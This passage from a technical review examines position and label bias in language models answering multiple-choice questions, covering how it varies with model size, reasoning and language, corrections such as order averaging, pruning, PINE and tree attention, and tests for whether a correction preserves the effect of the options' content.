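Most of the research on internal causes uses models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so it matters whether larger ones behave the same way. Li and colleagues tested eight models on MMLU, from Qwen3-1.7B to DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. They put every right answer at A, then at B, C and D, and measured the gap between the best and worst of the four scores. The table gives the gap in percentage points, without worked examples in the prompt:

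| Model | Direct answer | "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are much less biased. The direct answers support this only weakly. The smallest model has the largest gap, but Qwen3-235B has the second largest, and DeepSeek-V4 has a larger gap than the smaller DeepSeek-V3.2. With step-by-step reasoning, though, the gaps in the Qwen3 models shrink steadily with size. The options were always lettered A to D in order, so all these gaps combine label bias and position bias.

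A model with a small gap in English can have a large one in another language. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B's was 29.5 in Arabic. DeepSeek-V4's gap was at most 3.4 points in all five languages. Larger models also had no clear advantage when models wrote their own questions. On school subjects, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-30B used letters about as unevenly as Qwen3-4B, while Mistral-7B used them more evenly.

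Some findings from small models therefore carry over to larger ones better than others. The mixture of retrieval mechanisms seems to persist up to at least 72 billion parameters, but the size of a bias, and sometimes its direction, has to be measured again in each model.

### Biases hidden by high scores

Like a low RStd, a small gap may only mean that a model gets most questions right. Suppose a model answers some questions correctly wherever the right option appears, and picks the first option on the rest. If the first group makes up 98% of the questions, the model scores 100% when the right answers come first and 98% when they come anywhere else, a gap of 2 points. If that group makes up only 60%, the gap is 40 points, even though the model follows the same rule.

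Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, tested four commercial models on questions from five MMLU subjects, with the options in every possible order. The statistical test could detect position bias only when a model's accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Leading models score above that range on MMLU, and Tamba argues that finding no bias in their results shows only that the test cannot measure it. The upper limit probably depends on the number of questions, because a larger sample makes smaller differences detectable.

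More options can bring a strong model's accuracy back into a useful range. Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, asked models to find the one Korean sentence with a spelling or spacing error among correct ones. They used 30 such errors and made 1,000 random lists for each error and list length. To measure position bias, they took the share of a model's choices that fell in the first ten places and subtracted the share of right answers there. On the harder set of sentences, the results were:

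| Model | Accuracy, 4 options | Accuracy, 100 options | Excess choices in first ten places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 85.7% | 1.6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 71.7% | 2.5 points |
| A.X-4.0 | 89.0% | 56.6% | 1.5 points |
| HyperCLOVAX-Think | 92.6% | 21.2% | 52.6 points |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 81.2% | 14.0% | 31.2 points |

HyperCLOVAX-Think scored 92.6% with four options, but with 100 options, more than 60% of its choices fell in the first ten places. On an easier set of sentences, where it still got 80% right with 100 options, the excess was only 9.1 points. The model seems to favour early positions mainly when it cannot find the error.

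Gemini 3 Pro's result is evidence of robustness, because at 85.7% accuracy it made enough mistakes for a bias to show. A.X-4.0 made many more mistakes and still did not favour early options. When a model can't identify the correct answer, a position preference can determine its choice, but some models seem to have little such preference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a strong preference on SCOPE's null prompts, but this made little difference on real questions.

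### Whether reasoning helps

In Li and colleagues' tests, asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap in six of the eight models, left GPT-5.2's unchanged and increased DeepSeek-V3.2's. They also tested "thinking" modes, in which a model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. This reduced DeepSeek-V3.2's bias, but DeepSeek-V4 already had little bias with step-by-step prompting. They conclude that thinking models are nearly immune to position bias, but two models from one company are limited evidence, and the high-score problem applies here too.

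Reasoning does not always reduce position bias. Lin and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made Llama-3.1-8B more accurate on long lists but did little to reduce its preference for early options. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that, in economic choices, reasoning increased position bias in three small models and reversed its direction in a fourth. *More Thinking, More Bias* (2026) reports that position bias grows with the length of a model's reasoning.

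Longer reasoning may be linked to bias without causing it, because models tend to write more on questions they find difficult. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) divided DeepSeek-R1's answers to a set of mathematics problems into ten groups by length. Accuracy was 93.3% in the best groups, which were fairly short, and 44.4% in the longest. A model that chooses by position when it is unsure would show the most bias in the longest group, even if the length of its reasoning didn't cause it. Qwen3-30B-Thinking's accuracy in its longest group was only a few points below its peak, so this problem should be smaller for some models.

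A model's first guess can also affect how long it reasons. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) compared models' immediate answers with the answers they gave after reasoning. When the two differed more, the reasoning was at least 21% longer. If position influences the first guess, position bias could be lengthening the reasoning rather than resulting from it. *Value Leakage* (2026) found a similar problem in a study of how models' values affect their estimates. Longer reasoning went with less bias in most models, but the models also reasoned longer when their first estimate was on the side they disliked. The researchers therefore warn against concluding that longer reasoning prevents the bias.

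The apparently conflicting results on reasoning could all be correct. For example, a model might be unsure about 400 of 1,000 questions and pick the first option for all 400. Suppose reasoning settles 300 of these, and the model still picks the first option for the other 100, which it reasons about longest. The option's position then decides 10% of the answers instead of 40%, so reasoning has reduced the bias. But the answers with the longest reasoning are still the most biased, because they are for the questions that reasoning failed to settle.

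Reasoning could still add its own bias, for example if a model usually examines option A first and then generates reasons to keep it. *More Thinking, More Bias* includes a truncation test, which cuts the reasoning short. Such a test can control for question difficulty by comparing answers to the same question after different amounts of reasoning. For this to work, the early and late cuts have to come from the same questions, because only long chains can be cut late.

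Setting the amount of reasoning in advance avoids this difficulty. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested other cognitive biases this way, giving models the same questions with limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 thinking tokens and recording how many they used. No model's bias fell reliably as it reasoned more. A similar test of position bias would reorder the options at every limit and include enough options to keep accuracy between about 60% and 95%. If reasoning only settles questions the model is unsure about, the share of choices that depend on order should fall as the limit rises. If reasoning adds bias, that share should rise on at least some questions that the model answered consistently without reasoning.

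## Removing the bias by changing weights, activations or the attention mask

The simplest way to reduce selection bias is to run the model on several orders of the same options, average each option's probability across the runs and pick the option with the highest average. This requires no access to the model's internals. Changing the weights, activations or attention mask is worthwhile only if it works better than this or uses less compute.

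The narrowest internal changes remove a few attention heads, strengthen their outputs as CEDE does, or rewrite a single value vector. Broader changes make different assumptions about the bias:

| Change | What it assumes | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prune weights in the final matrix | A few weights carry much of the bias | None |
| Remove directions from the activations | The bias lies along a few fixed directions | Almost none |
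| Change the mask and position numbers | The order of the options has no meaning | From almost none to eight times the running time |
| Train on shuffled options | The model can learn to ignore order | None after training |
| Average over orders | The bias cancels out | One run per order |

### What averaging achieves

Suppose again that an option's score is the sum $c_{\text{option}} + b_{\text{label}} + p_{\text{place}}$. If a user rotates $K$ options under fixed letters, each option stands once at every letter and place, and its average score is

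$$\bar{s}_{\text{option}} = c_{\text{option}} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(b_k + p_k)$$

The second term is the same for every option, so averaging removes label bias and position bias together, even if we don't know which one the model has. But the score may not be a simple sum. For example, an option might score higher when it follows a weak one, and averaging over rotations would not remove this effect because rotation keeps most neighbours together. Only averaging over all $K!$ orders removes every effect of order.

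Liu, Go and colleagues (*Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, 2026) tested averaging on a decision model, which returns a probability for each option without writing text. They built it from Qwen3-1.7B by comparing the vector at the end of the prompt with the vector at the end of each option, much as the query-key score does, so the model never has to name a letter. They measured the accuracy drop, which is average accuracy minus the share of questions the model gets right in every order tested. On MMLU, averaging over four rotations cut the drop from 9.1 points to 2.5, while four random orders cut it to 4.3. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, ten rotations cut the drop from 17.1 points to 8.7, and eight random orders cut it to 7.8.

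Averaging over option orders made the answers more consistent but hardly more accurate. Using eight random orders raised average accuracy over seven test sets from 67.9% to 68.7%. Khan and L (2026), in *Maya a1*, found a similarly small gain with Laya, a small decision model. Voting over an average of 4.1 orders raised its accuracy from 69.1% to 69.7%. Most of Laya's mistakes were the same in every order, so voting could not correct them.

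Averaging over rotations is slow for long lists. With 151 options, Liu and colleagues needed a median of 4.8 seconds per question to run every rotation, compared with 0.04 seconds for a single run. Averaging also seems most needed on long lists. The researchers used a strict measure that counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every order tested. Under this measure, OpenAI's Decisions API, a commercial decision model, kept 97.8% of its average accuracy with four options but only 44.2% with 151. Part of that drop comes from the measure, because the researchers tested as many orders as there were options, and getting 151 orders right is harder than getting four right.

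### Pruning the final matrix

Choi, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*, removed weights from the matrix that turns the final vector into logits. They first ran the model on each of 32 questions with the options in every order. For each question, they subtracted the average vector in the orders it got right from the average in the orders it got wrong:

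$$b = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{x}\left(\bar{z}_{x}^{\text{wrong}} - \bar{z}_{x}^{\text{right}}\right)$$

They treat $b$ as the model's bias because each question's content stays the same when its options are reordered. However, the model's confidence and the letter it is about to give also differ between the right and wrong runs, so $b$ probably contains more than bias.

Next, they gave each number $i$ in the final vector the score

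$$b_i \sum_{j} W_{ij}$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the weight that connects it to the logit of token $j$. In Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, they set all the weights of the 32 highest-scoring numbers to zero. The logits of Llama 3 then ignore 32 of the 4,096 numbers in its final vector.

This is an odd way to find a letter preference, because the sum covers the whole vocabulary. A number that raised every token's logit equally would get a high score, even though it would not change any probability. A more direct score would compare the weights for the option letters, as in $b_i(W_{iA} - W_{iB})$.

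The other part of the method adds an "I don't know" option to the prompt and then picks the most probable of the real options. Choi and colleagues took the idea from surveys, where such an option can improve the quality of the answers. They tested each part alone and both together:

| Model and test set | Unchanged | Pruned | Option added | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 52.3% | 56.7% | 60.7% | 65.3% |
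| Llama-3-8B, MMLU-Redux | 41.8% | 43.1% | 47.3% | 48.3% |
| Bloomz-7B, ARC-Challenge | 43.9% | 46.8% | 48.9% | 48.8% |
| Mistral-7B, ARC-Challenge | 67.4% | 67.2% | 69.8% | 69.5% |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU-Redux | 46.4% | 46.4% | 48.6% | 48.6% |

The added option usually helped more than pruning, which did almost nothing for Mistral. The option's meaning explains only part of its effect, since Llama 3 still scored 63.4% on ARC-Challenge when the option's wording was changed to "I know the answer".

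Another result in the same paper suggests that much of Llama 3's bias came from how the researchers read its answers. When the model wrote out a reply to the same kind of prompt and they matched it to the most similar option, it scored 65.7% on ARC-Challenge without any correction, and it chose each letter almost exactly as often as that letter was right. In the main experiment, they scored each letter by adding the logits of two tokens, such as "A" and "A" after a space. Adding logits multiplies the probabilities, so a form of the letter that the model would almost never produce can still change which letter is chosen. Adding the probabilities would avoid this. Mistral and Bloomz did not do better when they wrote out their answers, so this doubt mainly concerns Llama 3, the model that pruning seemed to help most on ARC-Challenge.

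For four-option questions, finding the weights takes 768 runs (32 questions in 24 orders), and answering later questions requires no extra computation. The pruning also affects ordinary text. With 32 numbers pruned, a standard score for Llama 3's news summaries fell from 20.4 to 16.6, a drop of almost a fifth that Choi and colleagues call slight. With eight pruned, the score was 20.2.

### Removing position directions from reward models

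Changing activations allows a more targeted correction, because a researcher can remove one direction from a vector and leave the rest unchanged. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tried this on reward models, which developers use to score responses when training language models. If a reward model favours a position, the language models trained with it could learn the same preference.

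They gave each reward model a lettered question with a response such as "The answer is B", followed by the option's text. To find the direction for B, they averaged the final-layer vectors for right answers at B and subtracted the average for right answers at other letters. They did the same for A, C and D, made the resulting directions $p_k$ perpendicular to each other, and removed them from every new vector $h$:

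$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \sum_k (p_k \cdot h)\,p_k$$

The options were always in alphabetical order and the response named the letter, so these directions mix label bias with position bias.

The next table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions, in percentage points, before and after the removal. RewardBench 2 is a general test of whether a reward model prefers better responses.

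| Reward model | Spread, school maths | Spread, MMLU | Accuracy, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 27.7 → 4.3 | 15.0 → 7.7 | 26.4% → 24.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 10.8 → 7.9 | 5.3 → 4.2 | 79.8% → 79.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 7.8 → 6.4 | 2.0 → 2.0 | 85.4% → 85.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 17.2 → 16.0 | 1.4 → 1.5 | 69.8% → 69.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.6 → 7.7 | 0.8 → 0.9 | 89.4% → 89.4% |

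The largest improvement by far was in DeBERTa, an older model that is bad at the task. In a separate test on school maths problems, it preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one only 49.5% of the time. A model that guesses is equally accurate at every position, so DeBERTa's smaller spread doesn't mean it now chooses answers by their content.

The other models changed only slightly. Reward models usually compute the reward as a weighted sum of the numbers in the final vector. If these models do, removing these directions makes the average reward for a right answer the same at every position, at least on the questions used to find the directions. Any remaining spread must then come from preferences that vary between questions or affect wrong answers differently, which removing a fixed direction can't correct.

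Fein and colleagues also listed the options in a sentence without letters, which isolates position bias. They measured the accuracy gap between listing the right answer first and listing it last, and removed a direction found by comparing those two cases. On maths questions, the gap fell from 37.2 points to 8.7 in DeBERTa, from 7.5 to 2.5 in Skywork-Qwen-8B and from 24.3 to 19.1 in Skywork-Llama-8B. On MMLU, even DeBERTa's gap fell only from 19.1 to 18.2.

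Removing the position directions takes almost no computation, but it can change more than the bias. In Skywork-Qwen-8B, it reduced the average reward gap between good and bad responses on RewardBench 2 from 10.7 to 6.9. Fein and colleagues see this kind of narrowing as consistent with the loss of a spurious signal. But most ordinary responses do not pick from a list of options, so the directions may also carry information about quality. The ranking of responses barely changed, but the narrowing might affect training methods that use the size of the reward.

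### Letting segments attend to each other both ways

Pruning and direction removal reduce a bias after the model has formed it. Changing the attention mask and position numbers can keep the order of the options from influencing the model in the first place. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* does this without training, using a method called PINE (position-invariant inference). It treats each option, document or response as a segment and makes two changes in every layer and head:

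- **Attention:** tokens in each segment can attend to all the other segments, before or after their own. Within a segment, they still attend only to earlier tokens.
- **Position numbers:** each segment is treated as the last one when its own tokens attend. The others are sorted by how much attention they would get without positional encoding, with the most important placed nearest.

Neither change uses the original order, so the output cannot depend on it. Allowing attention in both directions while keeping the input positions worked almost as well on retrieved documents, but it does not guarantee that the answer stays the same when the order changes.

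The main test asked models to judge which of two responses was better. These are the results on the reasoning questions in RewardBench, an earlier version of the same benchmark:

| Model | Better response first | Better response second | Average of the two | Reported for random order | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 80.3% | 66.0% | 73.2% | 65.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 87.8% | 80.3% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 87.6% |
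| Qwen1.5-72B | 83.0% | 68.7% | 75.9% | 68.2% | 69.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.7% | 76.0% | 84.9% | 85.5% | 91.3% |

The paper compares PINE with the random order and reports gains of 8 to 10 points in most cases. But a random order should score close to the average of the two fixed orders, and for three of these models it scored lower than either, which the paper does not explain. Compared with the average, PINE gained almost nothing in Llama-3-8B, gained 3 to 7 points in Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, and lost about 7 in Qwen1.5-72B. PINE clearly makes judgments independent of order, but the evidence that it improves them is mixed.

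With two responses, PINE took about twice the normal running time, the same as running the model on both orders. With 20 retrieved documents, it took about eight times the normal time, far less than averaging over 20 rotations would take. The researchers had not optimised their code, so a faster version may be possible.

### Reading the options as parallel branches

A design that needs less computation stops the options from attending to each other. McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, call it Set-Based Prompting, and Liu and colleagues call their version tree attention. Suppose the radiator question ends at position 20. "Heat", "light", "solar" and "electrical" would all start at position 21, and each option's tokens could attend only to the question and to earlier tokens of the same option. The position numbers of the text after the options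 continue from the end of the longest option, and that text can attend to everything before it. An option's vectors therefore depend only on the question and the option itself. The last token combines them in a weighted sum, which is the same in any order.

Removing the bias this way requires both the mask and the shared positions. With the mask alone, rotary encoding would still place some options nearer to the last token. Egressy and Stühmer (2025) show in *Set-LLM* that with shared positions alone, a model whose tokens can attend in every direction cannot distinguish a prompt that calls Paris great and London awful from one that calls Paris awful and London great. Both prompts have the same words at the same positions.

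A model not trained with this layout has never processed several tokens at the same position, which could lower its accuracy. McIlroy-Young and colleagues report that the drop in accuracy is usually no larger than the variation from reordering the options. Brown and McIlroy (2025) found in *Order Independence With Finetuning* that training with the layout improved accuracy on MMLU and on two test sets outside the training data.

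Models that answer with a letter may have a further problem. They seem to work out that the right option is, say, second in the list, and then look up the second label. With parallel branches, no token has the information that an option is second. The decision model used by Liu and colleagues avoids this because it scores the options directly, which may be why it adapted so well. Their comparison of methods, averaged over seven test sets, gives the clearest evidence on costs:

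| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy drop | Processing per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 67.9% | 10.4 | 1 run |
| PriDe, applied to places | 67.9% | 12.5 | From about 1.2 runs with 4 options to 8.5 with 151 |
| Average over eight random orders | 68.7% | 3.5 | 8 runs |
| Shortlist, then average over rotations | 68.5% | 0 | 14 to 32 times the tokens |
| Separate encoding | 60.5% | 0 | About the same tokens |
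| Tree attention, no retraining | 66.8% | 0 | 1 run |
| Tree attention, trained | 67.9% | 0 | 1 run |

Separate encoding processes each option without the question and compares the options only at the end. This removes the effect of order, but an option's vectors cannot depend on the question. On questions with a negation, such as which item is not a mammal, separate encoding scored 44.4%, compared with 68.0% for the unchanged model. Placing the options before a passage causes a similar problem in ordinary models. Tree attention avoids this problem because the options can still attend to the question.

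Trained tree attention was as accurate on average as the unchanged model, but each training step took 20% longer. The median time per answer rose from 35.5 to 38.7 milliseconds on MMLU-Pro and from 413 to 598 milliseconds on questions about long documents. Exact invariance can also require more precise arithmetic, because computers round sums slightly differently when the terms are added in a different order. The method suits only options whose order has no meaning. An option such as "both of the above" would lose its meaning, because it refers to the options before it.

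The results with tree attention look much better than those from an earlier test of a similar mask. Llama-3-8B scored 56.5% on the reasoning questions in RewardBench when the two responses could not attend to each other and shared the same positions, compared with 73.4% with PINE. Judging two long arguments may depend more on detailed comparison than choosing between short options does. The decision model that used tree attention had also been trained on its task, whereas the Llama judge had not.

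### Training on shuffled options

Training on shuffled options is easier than changing the mask, and Khan and L compared the two in Laya. Every token in Laya can attend to every other, so its position bias cannot come from a causal mask and must enter through rotary encoding. Reordering the options changed Laya's answer to 25.8% of 951 questions. The researchers then trained it on 2,818 examples with the options in fixed order, in shuffled order, or shuffled and laid out as parallel branches. They also tested each version with 12 options that had identical descriptions, so that only the place or the letter could affect the choice:

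| Version | Answers that changed with order | Most likely place ÷ least likely | Unevenness over letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Laya | 25.8% | 4.9 | 12.5% |
| Fixed order | 11.4% | 1.4 | 4.3% |
| Shuffled order | 7.2% | 2.2 | 6.7% |
| Shuffled, parallel branches | 0.5% | 1.2 | 6.2% |

The last column is the share of probability that would have to move to make the letters equally likely. Shuffled training removed most of the changes in answer but left a clear preference for some positions when the options were identical. With three identical options, it did not reduce this preference. Parallel branches almost removed the preference, and the small amount that remained may be due to chance in how the letters were assigned.

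Shuffling contributed less than the first column suggests, because training in fixed order already removed more than half of the changes. Khan and L attribute 4.2 points to shuffling, but repeated training runs averaged 8.5% with shuffling and 11.3% without, and the individual results overlapped. Shuffling also left a stronger preference among identical options than fixed-order training did. Training on real questions may do little to remove such a preference, because the content usually determines the answer.

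Shuffling helped about as much in Liu and colleagues' study as in Laya. After four rounds of training, their model's accuracy drop was about a third smaller with shuffling than with a fixed order (9.5 points against 14.2). The drop was 10.4 points before this training, so shuffling reduced it only slightly, while the fixed order increased it, probably because the model overfitted to the repeated examples. Neither study suggests that shuffling alone is enough.

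In a larger test with 24 random orders of 12 options, the shuffled version of Laya was about equally accurate wherever the right answer appeared. Yet reordering the options still changed its answer on 10.7% of questions, compared with none for the version with parallel branches. The remaining effects of order must favour different positions on different questions. This explains why PriDe, which makes the same correction on every question, did not help in the decision model.

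### Why the letters still matter

Parallel branches remove $p_{\text{place}}$ from an option's score but leave $b_{\text{label}}$. Suppose a model reads "A. electrical" and "B. heat" as parallel branches and wrongly prefers "electrical" only because of its letter. It gives the same answer when "B. heat" is listed first, so it appears consistent. Swapping the letters to make "A. heat" and "B. electrical" changes the text inside each branch, and the model may then choose "heat". The usual reordering test also reassigns the letters, so the model's answers could still change.

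The results for Laya fit this. Parallel branches almost removed its preference for positions, but its preference for letters was about as strong as after shuffled training alone. Egressy and Stühmer removed the option numbers from their prompts because numbers imply an order and would break the guarantee. Without labels, a model must either write out its choice or score each option directly, as decision models do.

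If an application needs letters, a user could keep the parallel branches and average over different assignments of letters to options. With four options, four runs would give every option each letter once. Rotating the options in an unmodified model takes as much compute and reduces both label and position bias. But with the parallel branches, any remaining instability could come only from the labels, not from the order of the list.

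## Testing whether the choice still follows the content

A model that picks letters at random uses them equally often, so equal letter counts are weak evidence that an intervention has worked. A successful intervention has to remove the bias and preserve the effect of the options' content on the choice. A simple mathematical model of a two-option question makes these two requirements precise.

Let $d$ be the lead in logits that option X has over option Y because of what the two options say. Let $b$ be the lead that an option gains by standing first. On an ordinary prompt, $b$ combines label bias and position bias. The probability that the model chooses X is

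$$P(X \mid X \text{ first}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(d+b)}}, \qquad P(X \mid X \text{ second}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(d-b)}}$$

With $d = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, the model chooses X 82% of the time when X is first and 38% when it is second. Several kinds of intervention could narrow that gap or raise accuracy, but only one of them is clean:

| Intervention | $d$ | $b$ | X chosen when first | X chosen when second |
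|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1 | 82% | 38% |
| Clean removal of the bias | 0.5 | 0 | 62% | 62% |
| Damage that halves both terms | 0.25 | 0.5 | 68% | 44% |
| Damage that removes both terms | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Stronger content, same bias | 2 | 1 | 95% | 73% |

Halving both terms cuts the gap between the orders from 44 points to 24, but it also halves the model's preference for X. Removing both terms makes the letter counts perfectly even, but the model's choice no longer depends on the options' content. If X is the right answer, strengthening the content term raises average accuracy from 60% to 84% without changing the bias. The correction that strengthened the outputs of selected heads in Llama-2-7B may have worked partly in this way.

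Models usually give their most probable answer instead of sampling. The choice then changes with the order of the options whenever $|b|$ is larger than $|d|$. Lowering $b$ from 1 to 0.6 would remove 40% of the bias but change no answers on this question.

A model may have used the content even if its choice changes with the order. *Tampered ML* (2026) tested whether models could tell original machine-learning research from a version with a planted flaw. When a model was right in only one order, a second model checked the first model's stated reasons for the correct choice. Among the more capable models, those reasons identified the planted flaw more than 86% of the time (92.0% for Claude Opus 4.6). The content term probably favoured the original in most of these cases, but the bias was larger. The check covered only the order that the model got right, so it doesn't show whether the model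 noticed the flaw in the other order. Even when a model was right in both orders, the order often changed its reported confidence and the length of its reasoning, which a count of changed choices would miss.

### Even letters and unstable answers

Ok and colleagues separate two quantities that a single bias score mixes together. They ask each question once for every rotation of its options. If the model always chooses the same content, its answers to that question land once on each letter. Only questions with changing answers can make the letter counts uneven, so

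$$\text{unevenness of all answers} = \text{flip rate} \times \text{skew}$$

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen content changes. The skew is the standard deviation of the letters' shares among the answers to those questions. Both can be computed without an answer key. The overall score is their product, so a model that flips on 60% of questions with a skew of 0.05 gets the same score, 0.03, as one that flips on 10% with a skew of 0.30.

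Ok and colleagues compared two corrections on test sets with at least three options. One was PriDe, which divides out a model's average preference for each letter. The other runs each question with its options in a given order and in reverse, multiplies each option's two probabilities, and picks the option with the highest product. In this table, the changes in flip rate and skew are calculated from average changes in their logarithms. The accuracy range is how much accuracy changes when every right answer is placed at the best letter instead of the worst.

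| Correction | Flip rate | Skew | Accuracy range | Accuracy | Same wrong option in every order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 16.7 points | | |
| PriDe | unchanged | −32% | 9.6 points | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Order and reverse | −42% | −24% | 8.2 points | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |
| PriDe, then order and reverse | −42% | −37% | 5.3 points | +2.9 points | +6.6 points |

The two corrections led to similar accuracy ranges but differed in how well they kept model rankings stable. Reordering the options reversed the ranking of 15.4% of model pairs after PriDe, the same as before it was applied, compared with 10.6% after the other correction.

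PriDe can leave the flip rate unchanged if the bias varies between questions. Suppose $d$ is 0.5 on two questions, and the bias $b$ is 0 on the first question and 2 on the second. The model chooses the same content in both orders on the first question, and the first option in both orders on the second. Subtracting the average bias of 1 leaves $b = -1$ and $b = 1$. The model now chooses the second option in both orders on the first question, and still chooses the first option in both orders on the second. The letter counts are now even, but the chosen content changes with the order on both questions instead of one. In the real data, some questions started to flip after PriDe and slightly more stopped. Ok and colleagues do not determine how much of the remaining instability comes from variation in the bias between questions and how much from errors in estimating the average.

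The last column of the table is less worrying than it looks. Combining an order with its reverse made many answers stable but wrong, so stability can't be used as a measure of accuracy. But for about nine in ten of the newly stable wrong answers, the model had already chosen the same option more often than any other across the orders. Removing only the bias would leave such mistakes in place, because the model favours the wrong option based on the content.

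Flip rates also depend on the model's accuracy. If the model's answer to a question changes, at least one of its answers is wrong, so a model with four options and 95% average accuracy can flip on at most 20% of questions. An intervention that improves the model's knowledge therefore tends to lower the flip rate even if $b$ stays the same.

Accuracy can stay almost constant while the measured bias changes a lot. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, studied models that judge which of two responses is better. Three Qwen3 judges did not begin their replies with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs, but a researcher can still compare the logits of the two verdict tokens at the first position. On 924 such pairs, the verdict read from the logits changed with the order of the responses 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% when the judges wrote out their answers.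 Accuracy moved by less than one point in seven of ten conditions. An intervention could change how a model begins its reply, so a researcher should check that the logits still match the model's written answer.

### Moving one option through every place

Another test checks whether content affects the choice at all. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) used it on four-option questions from Ukraine's examination for judges, showing models the options without the question to find out whether they could still recognise the right answer. For 400 questions, he put the right answer in each of the four places in turn and kept the other options in the same relative order.

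If a model ignores content, its accuracy with the right answer at place $j$ is simply $q_j$, the rate at which it picks that place. These rates add up to one, so

$$\sum_{j=1}^{4} P(\text{correct} \mid \text{right answer at } j) = \sum_{j=1}^{4} q_j = 1$$

This holds however strongly the model prefers one place. A sum above one is evidence that the model uses the content.

| Model | Sum of the four accuracies | Best minus worst place | 95% interval for average accuracy |
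|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 1.085 | 18.0 points | 23.9% to 30.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.427 | 52.8 points | 32.5% to 38.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 2.009 | 8.5 points | 46.1% to 54.2% |

Sonnet 4.6 had a very strong position bias, but its choices also depended on the content. Its accuracy was 12.2% when the right answer was first and 65.0% when it was last, and it chose the last option 45.0% of the time overall. GPT-5.6 chose the right answer much more often and had little position bias. Nova Pro's average accuracy could be at chance level, since its interval includes 25%.

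Testing only one order of the options can be misleading. On a larger set of 8,128 questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 29.2% without seeing the question, apparently better than chance. It answered A 92% of the time, and A was right for 29% of the questions. Ovcharov calculates that favouring A this often would by itself have produced a score of 28.7%.

A strong bias can hide a preference based on content and lower the sum. In the two-option model with $d = 0.5$, the sum is 1.24 with no bias, 1.20 with $b = 1$ and 1.05 with $b = 3$. A sum close to one may therefore mean that content plays little part or that the bias outweighs it. Comparing the sum before and after an intervention is still useful. If a model usually favours the right answer, removing only the bias should bring the accuracies closer together and keep the sum at least as high. Damaging the model's use of content also brings the accuracies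 closer together, but it pushes the sum towards one.

The same reasoning applies to preference questions, which have no right answer. If content plays no part in the choice, the rates at which a model chooses any given option in each of the four positions add up to 1. If the model always chooses the same option wherever it appears, that option's rates add up to 4 and the other options' rates add up to 0.

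### Checks on a proposed correction

These tests need several controls before they can support a claim that an intervention has removed the bias:

- **Use every order, or at least every rotation.** Reversing four options swaps A with D and B with C. A model that favours both A and D would help the same option in both orders, so comparing an order with its reverse would miss the preference. Ok and colleagues found that, on average, about half of a model's letter preference, measured by its standard deviation, survives reversal in this way. Four rotations catch it, but they can still miss changes that appear only in some of the other 20 orders.
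- **Change the symbols.** An edit that only lowers the logit of "A" may do nothing for other labels. In Ovcharov's tests, Sonnet 4.6 picked the first place 9% to 10% of the time with Latin letters, Cyrillic letters or digits. It picked the last place 47.7% of the time with Cyrillic letters but 31.0% with digits. All three sets ran in their natural order, so a full test should also shuffle the labels.
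- **Test on other tasks and layouts.** Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, asked models to pick out their own answer from a list. Gemini 1.0 Pro had no position bias with two answers but strongly favoured the last of three or five. In the models they plotted, longer answers amplified whatever bias a model had. A correction that works on two short options may fail on five long ones. The heads may also be specific to a prompt. When Alam compared four prompt styles, the style explained 64% of the variation in a score meant to identify heads that carry social bias.
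- **Remove random heads too.** *BiasGym* (2025), a study of social bias, removes the same number of random heads for comparison. Several random sets from the same layers are better than one. Alam also checks that each removal changes the model's output, after a programming fault in an early run left the heads in place and produced what looked like a genuine lack of effect. If removing the selected heads does nothing, it also helps to remove other heads that should have an effect, which confirms that the test can detect one.
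- **Keep the answer key out of the intervention.** The edit to GPT-2's value vectors probably added the correct letter for each question. Replacing the answer key with random letters would expose this. If the edited model then scores well against the random key, the edit is supplying the answers.
- **Measure unrelated abilities.** A head may do several jobs, and zeroing it removes all of them. *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (2026) instead subtracts only the part of a head's output that lies along four directions linked to social bias. Even then, researchers should test ordinary text and record how much probability falls outside the option labels.

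Changes to the attention mask can guarantee that the order of the options has no effect, so they need less testing for position bias. They still need testing for bias towards certain option symbols and for effects on unrelated abilities.

### Preferences in both orders

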